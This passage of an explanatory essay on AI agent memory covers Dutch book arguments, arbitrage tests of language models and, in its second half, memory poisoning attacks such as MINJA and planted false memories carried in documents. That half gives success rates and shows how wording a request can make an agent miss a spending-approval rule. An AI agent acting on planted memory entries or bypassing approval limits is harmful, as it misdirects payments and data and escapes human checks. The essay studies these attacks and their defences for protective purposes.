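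Where a fact is stored therefore determines whether an agent's belief can still vary between conversations. In Claude Code, much of this choice is explicit. Anthropic tells programmers to reserve the file that Claude always reads for facts it should have in every session, such as build commands, and to add a line when Claude makes the same mistake twice. A rule that matters to only one part of a program can go in a separate file, which the software loads when Claude opens matching files. For example, a rule about checking the data that a program receives might load whenever Claude opens a file in a certain folder, even if the programmer never mentions data.

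A personal assistant could do something similar by loading every dietary note, including Omar's, whenever a task involves food. The triggers are harder to define for an assistant than for a program, where folders already divide the work.

One way to decide what belongs in the summary is to estimate what a fact's absence would cost. Let *p* be the chance that a conversation needs the fact, *r* the chance that a search would then find it, and *L* the harm if it is missing. The expected loss per conversation from leaving it to retrieval is

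*p* × (1 − *r*) × *L*

Suppose one conversation in 50 involves food, a search would find the allergy one time in ten, and a dinner with peanuts does harm worth $1,000. Leaving the allergy out of the summary then causes an expected loss of 0.02 × 0.9 × 1,000 = $18 per conversation. Including it in a 20-token line costs $0.00004 to read at the price used above. Token costs therefore wouldn't justify leaving it out, and the only reason to do so would be to save space or the model's attention for other facts.

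How often a user mentions a fact is a poor guide to this loss. The woman may talk about her job every day and her allergy once, but questions about her job usually mention it, so a search can find the relevant notes. The most important facts to include in the summary are those that are dangerous to miss and don't resemble the requests they're relevant to. A model that writes the summary can't measure *r* for requests that nobody has made yet, but the woman can anticipate some of them. ChatGPT's summary page lets users give instructions about which topics to bring up and when, so she could tell ChatGPT to check for peanuts whenever she asks about food, and for sesame whenever Omar is coming.

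## Whether context-dependent belief can be turned into a sure loss

When an agent considers a stored fact only if retrieval returns it, the agent can assign different probabilities to the same event in different contexts. The purchasing agent put the chance that Harrow's next order would arrive on time at 0.9 when its user wanted cheap brackets, and at 0.4 when its user asked which suppliers run late. If the agent also bets at those probabilities, someone who bets with it in both contexts can profit whether or not Harrow is late.

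### The Dutch book argument

Frank Ramsey wrote in "Truth and Probability" that anyone whose degrees of belief broke the laws of probability could have "a book made against him by a cunning bettor". A book is a set of bets, and philosophers call it a Dutch book if the person who accepts it loses whatever happens. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments*, Ramsey mentioned this only in passing, and philosophers have disagreed about what he meant to show. Bruno de Finetti later proved that a Dutch book can be made against a person if and only if their degrees of belief break the laws of probability.

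The argument treats degrees of belief as prices. Someone who gives a claim a probability of *q* should regard *qS* as a fair price for a ticket that pays *S* if the claim is true and nothing if it is false. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a person gives both a claim and its negation a probability of 0.51, so they would pay 51 cents for a $1 ticket on each. Exactly one ticket will pay, so they spend $1.02 to receive $1.

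Now suppose a trader sells tickets that pay £100 if Harrow's next order arrives on time. While the purchasing agent is looking for cheap brackets, its credence is 0.9 and it buys a ticket for £90. Later, while it is reviewing late suppliers, its credence is 0.4 and it sells the ticket back for £40. It has lost £50 and no longer holds a ticket, so Harrow's delivery can't change the result. For credences *p*₁ and *p*₂, with *p*₁ the higher, a stake of *S* and *n* rounds of trading,

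loss = *n* × *S* × (*p*₁ − *p*₂)

Ten rounds would cost the agent £500. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026), which looks for Dutch books in the probabilities that AI agents state, includes a test of this form. The agent states the probability of the same event under two descriptions, and any gap between its answers exposes it to a sure loss.

The agent's probabilities are coherent within each context. It gives on-time and late delivery probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 while buying, and 0.4 and 0.6 while reviewing suppliers. Each pair adds up to 1, so a trader must deal with the agent in both contexts to build a Dutch book from these probabilities. The agent would pay £90 for a ticket on punctuality while buying and £60 for a ticket on lateness while reviewing suppliers, a total of £150 for two tickets that together pay exactly £100.

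People make similar trades when they change their minds. Someone might buy the ticket for £90, hear that Harrow's drivers are on strike, and sell it for £40. Nobody could have counted on profiting from that, because the news might have been good. The purchasing agent received no news about Harrow between its two trades. Only the request changed, and the trader could know the effect in advance.

### What the trader would need

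The £50 loss depends on four assumptions:

1. The agent buys and sells at its credences.
2. The trader can choose or predict the context of each trade.
3. The agent doesn't recall the purchase when it makes the sale.
4. No spending limit or review stops the trades.

Most agents don't sell bets, and a model that states a probability may not act on it. Andrews and Sarkar (2026) warn in *Dutch Books for Language Models* that a model's stated probabilities may not correspond to its beliefs in any meaningful sense. An agent could also insist on a margin *m*, paying at most *S*(*p*₁ − *m*) for a ticket and selling it for no less than *S*(*p*₂ + *m*). It would then lose *S*(*p*₁ − *p*₂ − 2*m*). With a margin of 0.1, the purchasing agent would buy for £80, sell for £50 and lose £30. It would need a margin of 0.25 to lose nothing, which would rule out many good deals.

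The trader can partly control the context, because the wording of a request affects what the search retrieves. But an offer to bet on Harrow's punctuality has to mention punctuality, so it would resemble the note about late deliveries. The software would probably retrieve that note before the agent paid £90. The trader would do better with a deal that depends on punctuality without mentioning it, such as a prepaid order of Harrow brackets that is worth £100 to the workshop if it arrives by Friday and nothing if it arrives later. The agent might buy that order for £90 while looking for brackets and sell it for £40 while reviewing late suppliers.

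The software may save a note that the agent paid £90 for the order. Since the note names Harrow, the request about late suppliers may well retrieve it. But recalling the purchase would not necessarily prevent the sale. If the model still puts the chance of punctual delivery at 0.4, the order is now worth £40, whatever it cost, and an offer of £41 would look like a small gain. The note helps more if it leads the model to look for the facts behind its earlier £90 valuation.

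Foresight isn't enough to prevent the loss either, as Rabinowicz (2014) shows for human bettors in *Safeguards of a Disunified Mind*. Suppose the trader will make the second offer whether or not the agent accepts the first, and adds a small bonus to each. The agent can buy a bet for £89 when it values it at £90, and later sell it for £41 when it values it at £40. Each trade looks worthwhile when offered, even to an agent that knows the whole plan, but together they lose £48. Rabinowicz argues that a competent person who wants to be better off can be exploited this way only if they make the decisions separately. Someone who decided on both trades together would see the loss and refuse.

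Two trades are harder to decide on together when they happen at different times, and harder still for an agent whose prompt for one may not mention the other. Rabinowicz therefore concludes only that an agent has a reason to keep its probabilities consistent if it will make its decisions one at a time. Most AI agents make decisions this way.

A spending limit doesn't remove the gap between the two prices, but it limits how much the trader can take. *Measuring Coherence in Predictive Models* (2026) calculates the largest share of its initial money that a predictor can be made to lose for certain when its liability is limited:

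maximum share = *D* / (1 + *D*)

*D* measures the distance between the predictor's current probabilities and the ones it expects to have after updating. For a yes-or-no question, it is the gap between the two numbers. A gap of 0.5 gives 0.5 / 1.5, or a third. The purchasing agent would also lose a third if it had to set aside money for the worst outcome of each trade separately. It would need £90 to cover the purchase and £60 to cover the sale, and would lose £50 of that £150.

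Pausing to think can also prevent a bad trade. In an example from Elga and Rayo, Moriarty offers Watson a bet that costs £5 and pays £100 if a complicated sentence is true. The sentence is a contradiction, and Moriarty hopes Watson will decide too quickly to notice. Watson works through it piece by piece and declines. Thinking alone wouldn't be enough for the purchasing agent, because the facts it lacks are outside its prompt. It would have to search for them before committing any money, perhaps by looking up a supplier's delivery record. A much simpler safeguard is a program that compares purchases with sales. It would need no information about the agent's beliefs to detect that the agent had bought something for £90 and sold it for £40.

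### Whether the trades prove irrationality

A sensible agent might refuse the ticket because a stranger who offers to sell it may know something about Harrow. Rabinowicz accepts that even a fully rational person can lose to someone who knows more. A Dutch book therefore counts against a person's beliefs only if whoever offers the bets knows no more than that person does. The trader needs no information about Harrow's lorries or drivers, but does know that the agent will quote 0.9 in one context and 0.4 in another. The agent doesn't know this in either context.

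Rabinowicz points out that the sure-loss argument has to assume people know their own probabilities. The purchasing agent doesn't, so the trades are weaker evidence that it is irrational than they would be for a person who knew both probabilities. This also makes the trades a more realistic danger, because the agent can't notice the problem from inside either conversation.

Christensen (1996), in *Dutch Book Arguments De-Pragmatized*, regards vulnerability to a Dutch book as a sign that something is wrong with the beliefs themselves, much as a contradiction would be, even for someone with no interest in money. He doesn't think the argument was ever about practical danger. No bookmaker knows everyone's exact degrees of belief and can force people to bet. On this reading, the purchasing agent's beliefs could be at fault even if it never met a trader.

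But Christensen's argument applies when a single set of beliefs makes all the bets look fair. Beliefs that someone holds at different times don't have to agree in the same way. He adds that people can reasonably distrust their future beliefs, for example when they expect to forget things. It is debatable whether the purchasing agent's two estimates belong to a single set. They don't if its beliefs are whatever guides its action in each context.

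A married couple with a joint bank account could lose £50 to the same trader if she thought Harrow's chance was 0.9 and he thought it was 0.4. The loss wouldn't show that either of them was irrational, only that they should talk before spending their money. The purchasing agent's two estimates may also be reasonable given what was in the prompt each time. Unlike the couple, though, the agent keeps all the relevant facts in one store and could consult them before either trade. The Dutch book is therefore good evidence of a fault in how the agent uses its memory, but much weaker evidence that the model reasoned badly in either conversation.

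### Paying to reverse a decision

An agent can also suffer a sure loss when nobody is trying to exploit it. Harrow was £200 cheaper than a rival that is never late, and a missed Friday delivery cost £1,000. Suppose cancelling an order with either company costs £60, and the user makes three ordinary requests in one week.

| Day | Request | Chance that Harrow is on time | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|---|
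| Monday | Find the cheapest brackets we can get by Friday | 0.9 | Orders from Harrow |
| Tuesday | Check our open orders for suppliers that run late | 0.4 | Cancels and orders from the rival |
| Wednesday | See whether we can get the brackets cheaper by Friday | 0.9 | Cancels and orders from Harrow again |

On Tuesday the agent expects lateness to cost £600. Switching to the rival costs £260, including the fee, so the agent expects to save £340. On Wednesday it expects lateness to cost only £100. Switching back saves £200 on the brackets, so after subtracting that £100 and the fee, the agent expects to be £40 better off. The company now has the same order it had on Monday but is £120 poorer because of the fees, whether or not Harrow delivers on time. Both switches look worthwhile to the agent with any fee below £100.

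This loss needs fewer assumptions than the trader's profit. The different contexts arise from the user's normal work, and the agent only has to place and cancel orders, which is already its job. The cycle probably wouldn't last long, though. If the software saved a note that the agent had cancelled because Harrow often runs late, it might well retrieve that note for Wednesday's request. Staff would probably also notice repeated cancellations. A single reversal is more plausible, and it would still cost the company £60 that it could have saved by ordering from the rival on Monday.

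The fees are also small compared with the cost of a wrong decision. If Harrow's real chance of being on time is 0.4, leaving the order with Harrow costs £400 more on average than using the rival. An agent that estimated 0.9 in every context would never pay a cancellation fee, and no trader could build this Dutch book against it, but it would keep choosing the wrong supplier. Making the two estimates agree helps the company only if the shared estimate is close to Harrow's real chance.

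### Arbitrage tests of language models

In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) measured how much a trader could win from language models if the models' stated probabilities were prices. They asked the models to forecast groups of related events, with a separate query for each question, and checked the answers against ten rules. For example, the probabilities of a claim and its negation should add up to 1, and two wordings of the same question should get the same answer.

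Their main score is the profit that a trader could guarantee against a market whose prices are the model's forecasts. If the model gives a claim probability *p* and its negation probability *q*, the score is

*V* = −2 ln(√(*p*(1 − *q*)) + √((1 − *p*)*q*))

A group of forecasts fails if *V* is at least 0.01, which is about the score for probabilities of 0.5 and 0.6. OpenAI's o1-mini, an early reasoning model, failed the negation rule in 58 per cent of groups from one collection of questions and 52 per cent from another. It failed the rewording rule in 56 and 53 per cent, respectively. If the purchasing agent gave 0.9 to a punctual delivery in one context and 0.6 to a late one in the other, *V* would be 0.34.

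Paleka and colleagues also tried to repair the forecasts by asking a model related questions and adjusting its answers to fit one another. This made the model more consistent on the rules they used for the adjustment, but didn't reliably improve consistency on other rules or make the forecasts more accurate.

Andrews and Sarkar tested 15 newer models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. They showed each model 60 days of a stock's returns and asked for the probabilities of 14 events on the next trading day. They asked each question in a separate session, much as a user might ask questions in different conversations. A program then found the set of bets with the largest guaranteed profit per unit staked. One model gave probabilities of 0.4000 and 0.3833 to returns in two neighbouring ranges, but 0.8167 to a return in the combined range. A trader who bought bets on the separate ranges and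 sold a bet on the combined range would gain about 0.011 per unit staked.

The average profit ranged from 0.002 for GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2. The invented purchasing agent would score 0.25, because the trader splits the stake between two trades with a price gap of 0.5. That makes it less coherent on this measure than any of these models. The profits only measure inconsistency, since nobody can trade at the models' forecasts.

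When GPT-OSS-120B answered all 14 questions in one prompt rather than separately, its incoherence almost disappeared. Chance doesn't explain the difference, because the model gave the same answer 95 per cent of the time when asked again. Most of the irrelevant remarks that Andrews and Sarkar added to the prompt, such as one about a phone battery being at 70 per cent, increased its incoherence, sometimes tenfold. Irrelevant memories might have a similar effect on an agent that retrieves them, but the experiment didn't test this.

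*Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (Dragonevskiy, 2026) considers a case closer to the supplier example, in which a model is trained on text from two groups of writers who disagree about a claim and write in different styles. If three quarters of the text in the first style comes from writers who assert the claim, and three quarters of the text in the second comes from writers who deny it, a model that predicts the text perfectly will give the claim a probability of 0.75 in the first style and 0.25 in the second. The model is coherent within each style, but a trader can buy a ticket that pays £1 if the claim is true for 25 pence in the second style, sell it back for 75 pence in the first and keep 50 pence.

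Dragonevskiy agrees that style is evidence about who wrote the text, which could be used to defend the model. The reply is that users choose how to word their questions, and their choice is no evidence about the claim itself. Likewise, a request to the purchasing agent for cheap brackets is no evidence that Harrow is punctual.

Dragonevskiy also asked small open models about the same claims in Russian, as yes-or-no questions, and in English, as true-or-false questions. The guaranteed profit averaged 0.15 per unit staked for a model with 1.5 billion parameters and 0.064 for one with 7 billion. These profits correspond to average price gaps of about 0.30 and 0.13. The larger model was almost perfectly consistent about capital cities but did badly on mountain heights and river lengths. The study is a single-author preprint, and these figures come from an analysis made after the planned test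 had found negligible incoherence.

Training the smaller model against a simulated trader reduced the trader's average profit between the two formats from 0.097 to 0.041. This training addresses inconsistent answers to the same question when the wording changes. It couldn't supply a delivery record that the search had left out of the prompt, but it might teach a model to be less confident when the record is missing.

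None of these three studies tested an agent with a memory store, and Paleka and colleagues left retrieval-based forecasters for future work. In Andrews and Sarkar's main test, every question about a stock came with the same price history, so the inconsistency came from the model and not from missing facts. The purchasing agent's £50 loss and £120 in cancellation fees are therefore calculated rather than observed in a test.

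Researchers could test this directly with a fairly simple experiment. They could have an agent with stored notes quote prices for the same event in two separate conversations, then have it quote again with all the relevant notes in both prompts and see how much of the price gap remained.

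## How users and attackers can take advantage of selective retrieval

The trader could make a sure profit from the purchasing agent only by predicting what it would retrieve and finding a deal it would judge differently depending on which notes it retrieved. Other people can benefit from selective retrieval with less effort. A user can word a request so that the agent doesn't retrieve an inconvenient note, or collect conflicting promises from the agent and keep the better one. An outsider may be able to plant a note that the agent retrieves only when a particular topic comes up, and someone who checks the agent by asking what it remembers may find nothing wrong.

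### Requests that miss a restriction

Suppose the purchasing agent's store includes a note that any order above £5,000 needs the finance director's approval. If an employee asks "Can I spend £6,000 on steel?", the agent will probably retrieve that note. If the employee writes "Get everything in for the Hartley job" instead, the search may return only notes about the job and the usual steel supplier, and the agent may place the same £6,000 order without asking anyone. The employee may not have intended this, but a colleague who has noticed that requests about money lead to questions could use the vaguer wording on purpose.

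A user or attacker could get past a stored rule by wording a request so that the agent's search misses it, which requires no access beyond the ability to send requests. Doing this on purpose takes some trial and error, since users can't normally see which notes a search returned. InMind's low retrieval rates for indirect requests are good evidence that it can happen by accident. But InMind tested personal facts chosen to be hard to find, and nobody in the experiment was trying to avoid a rule, so the claim that people can do it deliberately is an inference.

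Some rules may also be harder to avoid retrieving than InMind's facts. In *Hidden in Memory*, Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026) placed one false memory in a store of 40 to 60 entries and retrieved the five entries nearest to each request. The search returned a false fact or opinion about the user for 3 to 6 per cent of requests on unrelated topics, but it returned a false instruction about how to do some work for 98 or 99 per cent of unrelated work requests. An instruction about work resembles almost any request for work, so the search might well return the spending rule for the Hartley job too, at least until the store holds many other rules.

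### Promises collected from different conversations

In another invented example, a tool-hire company uses an agent to answer customers' questions. A digger costs £100 a day, or £560 for a week paid in advance. The company refunds unused days, except on the weekly deal. A builder asks for the best price for a week, and the agent offers £560. In a separate conversation, he asks whether he can get a refund if he finishes early. The agent's search returns the refund rule but not the exception, so the agent says yes.

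He finishes after four days and presents both replies. If the company honours them, it refunds three sevenths of £560 and he pays £320. He would otherwise have paid £400 at the daily rate, or £560 under the weekly deal's real terms.

The builder can do this by holding several conversations and keeping copies of the replies, as long as the company is willing or obliged to honour them. He doesn't have to predict what the agent will retrieve, because he can ask many questions and use only the answers that suit him. Andrews and Sarkar's models were often incoherent across separate sessions, but they had no memory stores and nobody tried to hold them to their answers, so we can only infer that the builder would gain.

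The company could prevent it by saving every offer under the customer's account number and loading those offers whenever that customer writes. A lookup by account number doesn't depend on how he words his question.

### Planted entries that surface on one topic

Memory poisoning means getting false or harmful entries into an agent's memory store. Selective retrieval can help an attacker, because a planted entry may have no effect until a request on the right topic retrieves it. The experiments differ mainly in how the attacker gets the entry into the store.

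In AgentPoison, an attack published in 2024, the attacker writes entries directly to the memory store, and the agent retrieves them when a request contains a particular trigger. Singh (2026), in *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?*, reports that the attack succeeded at least 80 per cent of the time with fewer than one entry in a thousand poisoned. Dong, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction*, object that attackers seldom have direct access to the store or control over other people's requests.

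Their own attack, MINJA, requires neither. The attacker is an ordinary user of an agent that keeps one memory store for all its users. The attacker sends requests that lead the agent to write misleading records of its own work. These records might link one patient's ID to another patient's data, so that a later request for the first patient's prescription returns the second patient's. Dong and colleagues tested agents for online shopping, medical records and general-knowledge questions, running on GPT-4 and GPT-4o. On average, the attacker got the records into memory in 98.2 per cent of attempts and produced the intended faulty reasoning in 76.8 per cent.

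*Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (2026) points out that these tests mostly used idealised conditions. The attack also depends on a shared store, because if each user had a private one, the attacker would first have to take over the victim's account.

#### An attack through a document

In the attack Pulipaka and colleagues studied, the attacker controls only a document, web page or email that the user shows to the assistant, and has no account or access to the memory store. Text in that material causes the assistant to save a false memory about the user. Xu, Dai and Zhang (2026) explain in *Contextual Agentic Memory is a Memo, Not True Memory* that automatic saving makes this worse because an agent that saves untrusted text can carry it into later conversations. Without memory, the harm usually ends with the conversation.

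The researchers paired 700 documents with false memories and tested six models. When the models controlled their own memory, GPT-5.5 saved 99.8 per cent of the false facts and opinions about the user and 91.5 per cent of the harmful work instructions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 saved 64.2 and 6.5 per cent, respectively.

They then started new conversations without the document, using a second language model to choose which memories to load. For the five models with complete results, the table shows the percentage of attempts in which the whole attack worked, meaning that the assistant saved the false memory, retrieved it later and acted on it.

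| Model | False fact or opinion, related request | False fact or opinion, unrelated request | Harmful instruction, related request | Harmful instruction, unrelated request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 41.0 | 1.0 | 63.0 | 3.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 58.0 | 0.0 | 65.0 | 2.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52.0 | 0.0 | 3.0 | 0.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 73.9 | 0.0 | 60.0 | 5.0 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 69.0 | 1.0 | 66.0 | 3.0 |

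The topic of the request mattered far more than the choice of model, except for Claude's low score on harmful instructions. Claude did well on these because it rarely saved them. When the researchers put such instructions into its memory directly, it acted on them in 60 per cent of related tasks, compared with 79 to 89 per cent for the other models.

They also tried 25 attacks on each of three live products. ChatGPT and Claude each saved the false memory 24 times, and Kimi saved it 22 times. The attacks had already worked in the laboratory, so the results show that the products share the weakness but don't measure how often a new attack would succeed.

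#### A store that is already full

In *MemoryDojo*, Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) tested how a single poisoned tool result affected an agent's later work on ordinary tasks, using GPT-5.6 Luna and five memory systems. When all the tasks were of one kind, such as banking, and the attack text was tuned to the memory system, the agent did what the attacker wanted in 9 to 46 per cent of later tasks.

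For a more realistic test, they first filled each store with about 50 ordinary conversations and then mixed banking, travel, office and messaging tasks.

| System | Later tasks that retrieved the poison (%) | Later tasks in which the attack worked (%) | Runs in which it worked at least once (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 37.98 | 4.66 | 31.45 |
| Graphiti | 5.32 | 1.54 | 12.90 |
| Letta | 7.94 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
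| Mem0 | 19.38 | 2.58 | 21.77 |
| Memora | 44.18 | 5.32 | 45.16 |

Four of the systems stored the poison in more than 95 per cent of runs, so failures usually came later, when the poison had to compete with other memories or didn't suit the task. Part of the drop comes from mixing the tasks, since the attack worked less often on kinds of work it wasn't aimed at. But an attack with a low success rate per task can still do serious harm, since one payment to the wrong account may be all the attacker wants. With Memora, the attack worked in only about one task in 19 but at least once in nearly half the runs.

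Deleting the original entry may not end the attack. In all five systems, Yang and colleagues found later entries that were also poisoned. An agent that acts on a planted instruction may save a record of doing so, which makes the instruction look like established practice.

Other attacks depend on memory stores that are unusually easy to fill. According to *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026), an earlier attack on agents that search the web had to store the same text hundreds of times, and simply removing duplicates would stop it.

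### Checking an agent by asking it questions

If a manager asks the purchasing agent for its approval limit, it will probably answer £5,000. That shows the rule is stored, but not that the agent will retrieve it for the Hartley job. InMind found the same gap between direct questions and indirect requests.

Asking an agent about planted entries can mislead in the opposite way. The question "Do you have any suspicious instructions?" doesn't resemble a planted note that the user prefers a certain brand of drink, so the search may miss the note and the model may report that it found nothing. This follows from how similarity search works, but Pulipaka and colleagues didn't ask their agents to report planted memories.

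Giving the agent sample tasks is a better test only if the tasks are on the right topic. Kimi saved nearly all the false facts and opinions, so its figures in the table are close to the rates for an entry already in the store. If such an entry affects 1 per cent of unrelated requests, and the results are independent, 50 unrelated tasks would all miss it with probability

0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.61

On the right topic, the entry affects 69 per cent of requests, so an auditor who runs two test tasks has about a 10 per cent chance (0.31²) of missing it. But an auditor who doesn't know what the attacker wanted would have to test a great many topics.

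An agent that behaves well on the relevant topic may still have a harmful instruction in its memory. In the 108 cases where GPT-5.5 had such an instruction in memory and didn't act on it, it ignored the instruction without comment in 94 and openly refused in 12. Claude refused more often, in 49 of 134 cases. An ignored instruction stays in the store, and a later request may retrieve it in a context where it seems more relevant.

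Reading the store directly avoids these problems because it doesn't depend on a search. It requires administrator access or a product page that shows every entry, and reading several thousand entries takes a lot of time.

### When the poison is in the summary

An always-loaded summary gives the auditor much less to read, but anything planted in it reaches every conversation. Pulipaka and colleagues compared retrieving selected memories with putting every memory in the prompt. The two gave similar results when requests were related to the planted entries. On unrelated requests, loading everything raised the highest attack success rate for any model from 1 per cent to 5 per cent for false facts and opinions, and from 5 per cent to 11 per cent for harmful instructions. The models mostly ignored planted entries unrelated to the request, so a poisoned summary affects far fewer conversations than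 it reaches.

Their estimate for embedding search is higher still, at 10 to 27.5 per cent for harmful instructions on unrelated requests. They didn't measure how often models used the entries this search returned, but assumed the same rate as for entries the second language model had picked as relevant. Models are probably more inclined to follow those relevant entries, so the estimate is likely too high.

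Letta's always-loaded notes, called core memory, carry a different risk. When Letta's store began empty, the system still retrieved the poison in over half of tasks more than 30 sessions later, while most of the other systems retrieved it less and less. When the store already held 50 conversations, the attack never worked. Yang and colleagues suggest that the existing memories affected what Letta promoted to core memory. An always-loaded memory may therefore be hard to poison once it is well filled, but poison that gets in early may stay for a long time.

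A false line in a summary is easy to correct but may be difficult to spot. ChatGPT's visible summary can be incomplete, so a false memory may not appear in it. Even a visible line about a favourite brand looks the same whether it came from the user or from a web page, unless the software records the source.

### Defences and their costs

#### Labelling untrusted text

The easiest defence is to tell the model which text to distrust. Pulipaka and colleagues tried a general warning about outside documents, a label marking the start and end of an untrusted document, and an instruction that an automatic process had repeatedly rewritten to fix its failures. The table shows the percentage of false facts and opinions each model saved. In every row except the first, the attacker had adapted the attack to get around such defences.

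| Defence | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.5 | Kimi K2.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.4 | 99.8 | 95.0 | 96.2 |
| General warning | 93.2 | 90.4 | 98.8 | 96.6 |
| Label | 84.0 | 4.8 | 3.2 | 67.4 |
| Warning and label | 26.4 | 2.6 | 3.0 | 56.4 |
| Rewritten instruction | 2.6 | 15.2 | 64.6 | 25.2 |

Claude and Gemini saved almost nothing with any of the last three defences. No single defence worked for every model, so a developer would have to test each model separately and repeat the tests after changing it.

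With the rewritten instruction, GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2.5 still saved things when users asked directly. But the instruction allows a save only when the user's own message requests one, so an assistant that followed it would save nothing from a travel itinerary the user uploaded without comment. Alternatively, a separate model could scan each document and remove hidden instructions. The best scanner located them accurately, but scanning adds a model run for every document.

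#### Reviewing what the agent saves

Software can also check each entry before saving it. These checks work best against entries that are plainly false or harmful. *MemPoison* (2026) reports that they protect much less against subtler attacks, such as entries that do harm only in combination or in a particular context. Moderation filters also failed against MINJA, because its records contain plausible reasoning and look harmless on their own.

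A user asked to approve each entry might catch a false allergy, but would find it harder to catch a plausible instruction about where to archive finished reports, especially when approving 20 entries a day. Pulipaka and colleagues didn't test user review, correction or deletion. Saving fewer entries would also reduce the risk, but *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) found that the same eager saving and retrieval that expose an agent to poisoning also help it with long tasks.

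#### Limiting how far a weak source can change a belief

Singh proposes a cap based on where a claim came from. The system, called Nous, stores a probability for each possible value of a fact and gives every new claim a reliability

*r* = min(trust in the source, confidence of the wording)

Confident wording can therefore never raise a claim above the trust given to its source. When there are two possible values, a new claim changes the odds in favour of the value it supports as follows:

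new odds = old odds × *r* / (1 − *r*)

Suppose the purchasing agent is 90 per cent sure of Harrow's bank details, and a web page claims that they have changed. If the software judged the claim by its wording alone, it might assign a reliability of 0.96, the average for confidently worded poison in Singh's test. The odds that the new details are correct would then rise from 1/9 to 24/9, a probability of 73 per cent. If the software capped the reliability of web pages at 0.2, the odds would instead fall to 1/36, and repeating the claim would lower them further.

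In a simulation with four trusted observations and up to 50 false ones, the capped system never adopted the false value. Systems that kept the newest claim, counted claims or judged their wording all adopted it in every trial with 50 false observations. The protection held for sources with a trust of up to 0.5 and failed above about 0.55. That limit applies to a choice between two values. By the same formula, the limit for three values would be about a third.

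The main drawback also follows from this arithmetic. If a source's trust is below 0.5, the system treats its claim as evidence that the claim is false, even when it is true. When Singh sent genuine corrections through a source with a trust of 0.3, average accuracy fell from 100 to 54 per cent. If Harrow really had changed its bank and announced the change only on its website, the agent would go on paying the old account.

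The cap also fails when false information passes through a trusted tool. If the software gives the output the same high trust level as the tool, the attack succeeds every time. Singh says preventing this requires tracing every claim to its original source, but doesn't implement that for real systems. The tests were synthetic, with trust levels fixed in advance, and covered only attempts to overwrite an established fact. An instruction to send finished reports to a new address may have no established fact to overwrite, so it isn't clear how much the cap would help against attacks like those in *Hidden in Memory*.

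#### Keeping limits outside memory

The approval rule would be safer in the ordering software, which could hold any order above £5,000 until the finance director approved it. The software would check the order itself, so the rule would apply however the employee had worded the request and whether or not the search had found the note. A planted instruction to skip approval wouldn't work either. None of these memory studies tested such limits, so the argument for them is based on how they work rather than on measured results.

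They would delay urgent orders, though, and someone could split a £6,000 order in two to avoid them unless the software added up related purchases. They also work only for rules that a program can check. A program can compare an upload address with a list of approved ones, but it can't easily tell whether a menu is safe for a guest with an allergy. A developer can put a rule like that in the instructions that the model always reads, but the model may still overlook it.
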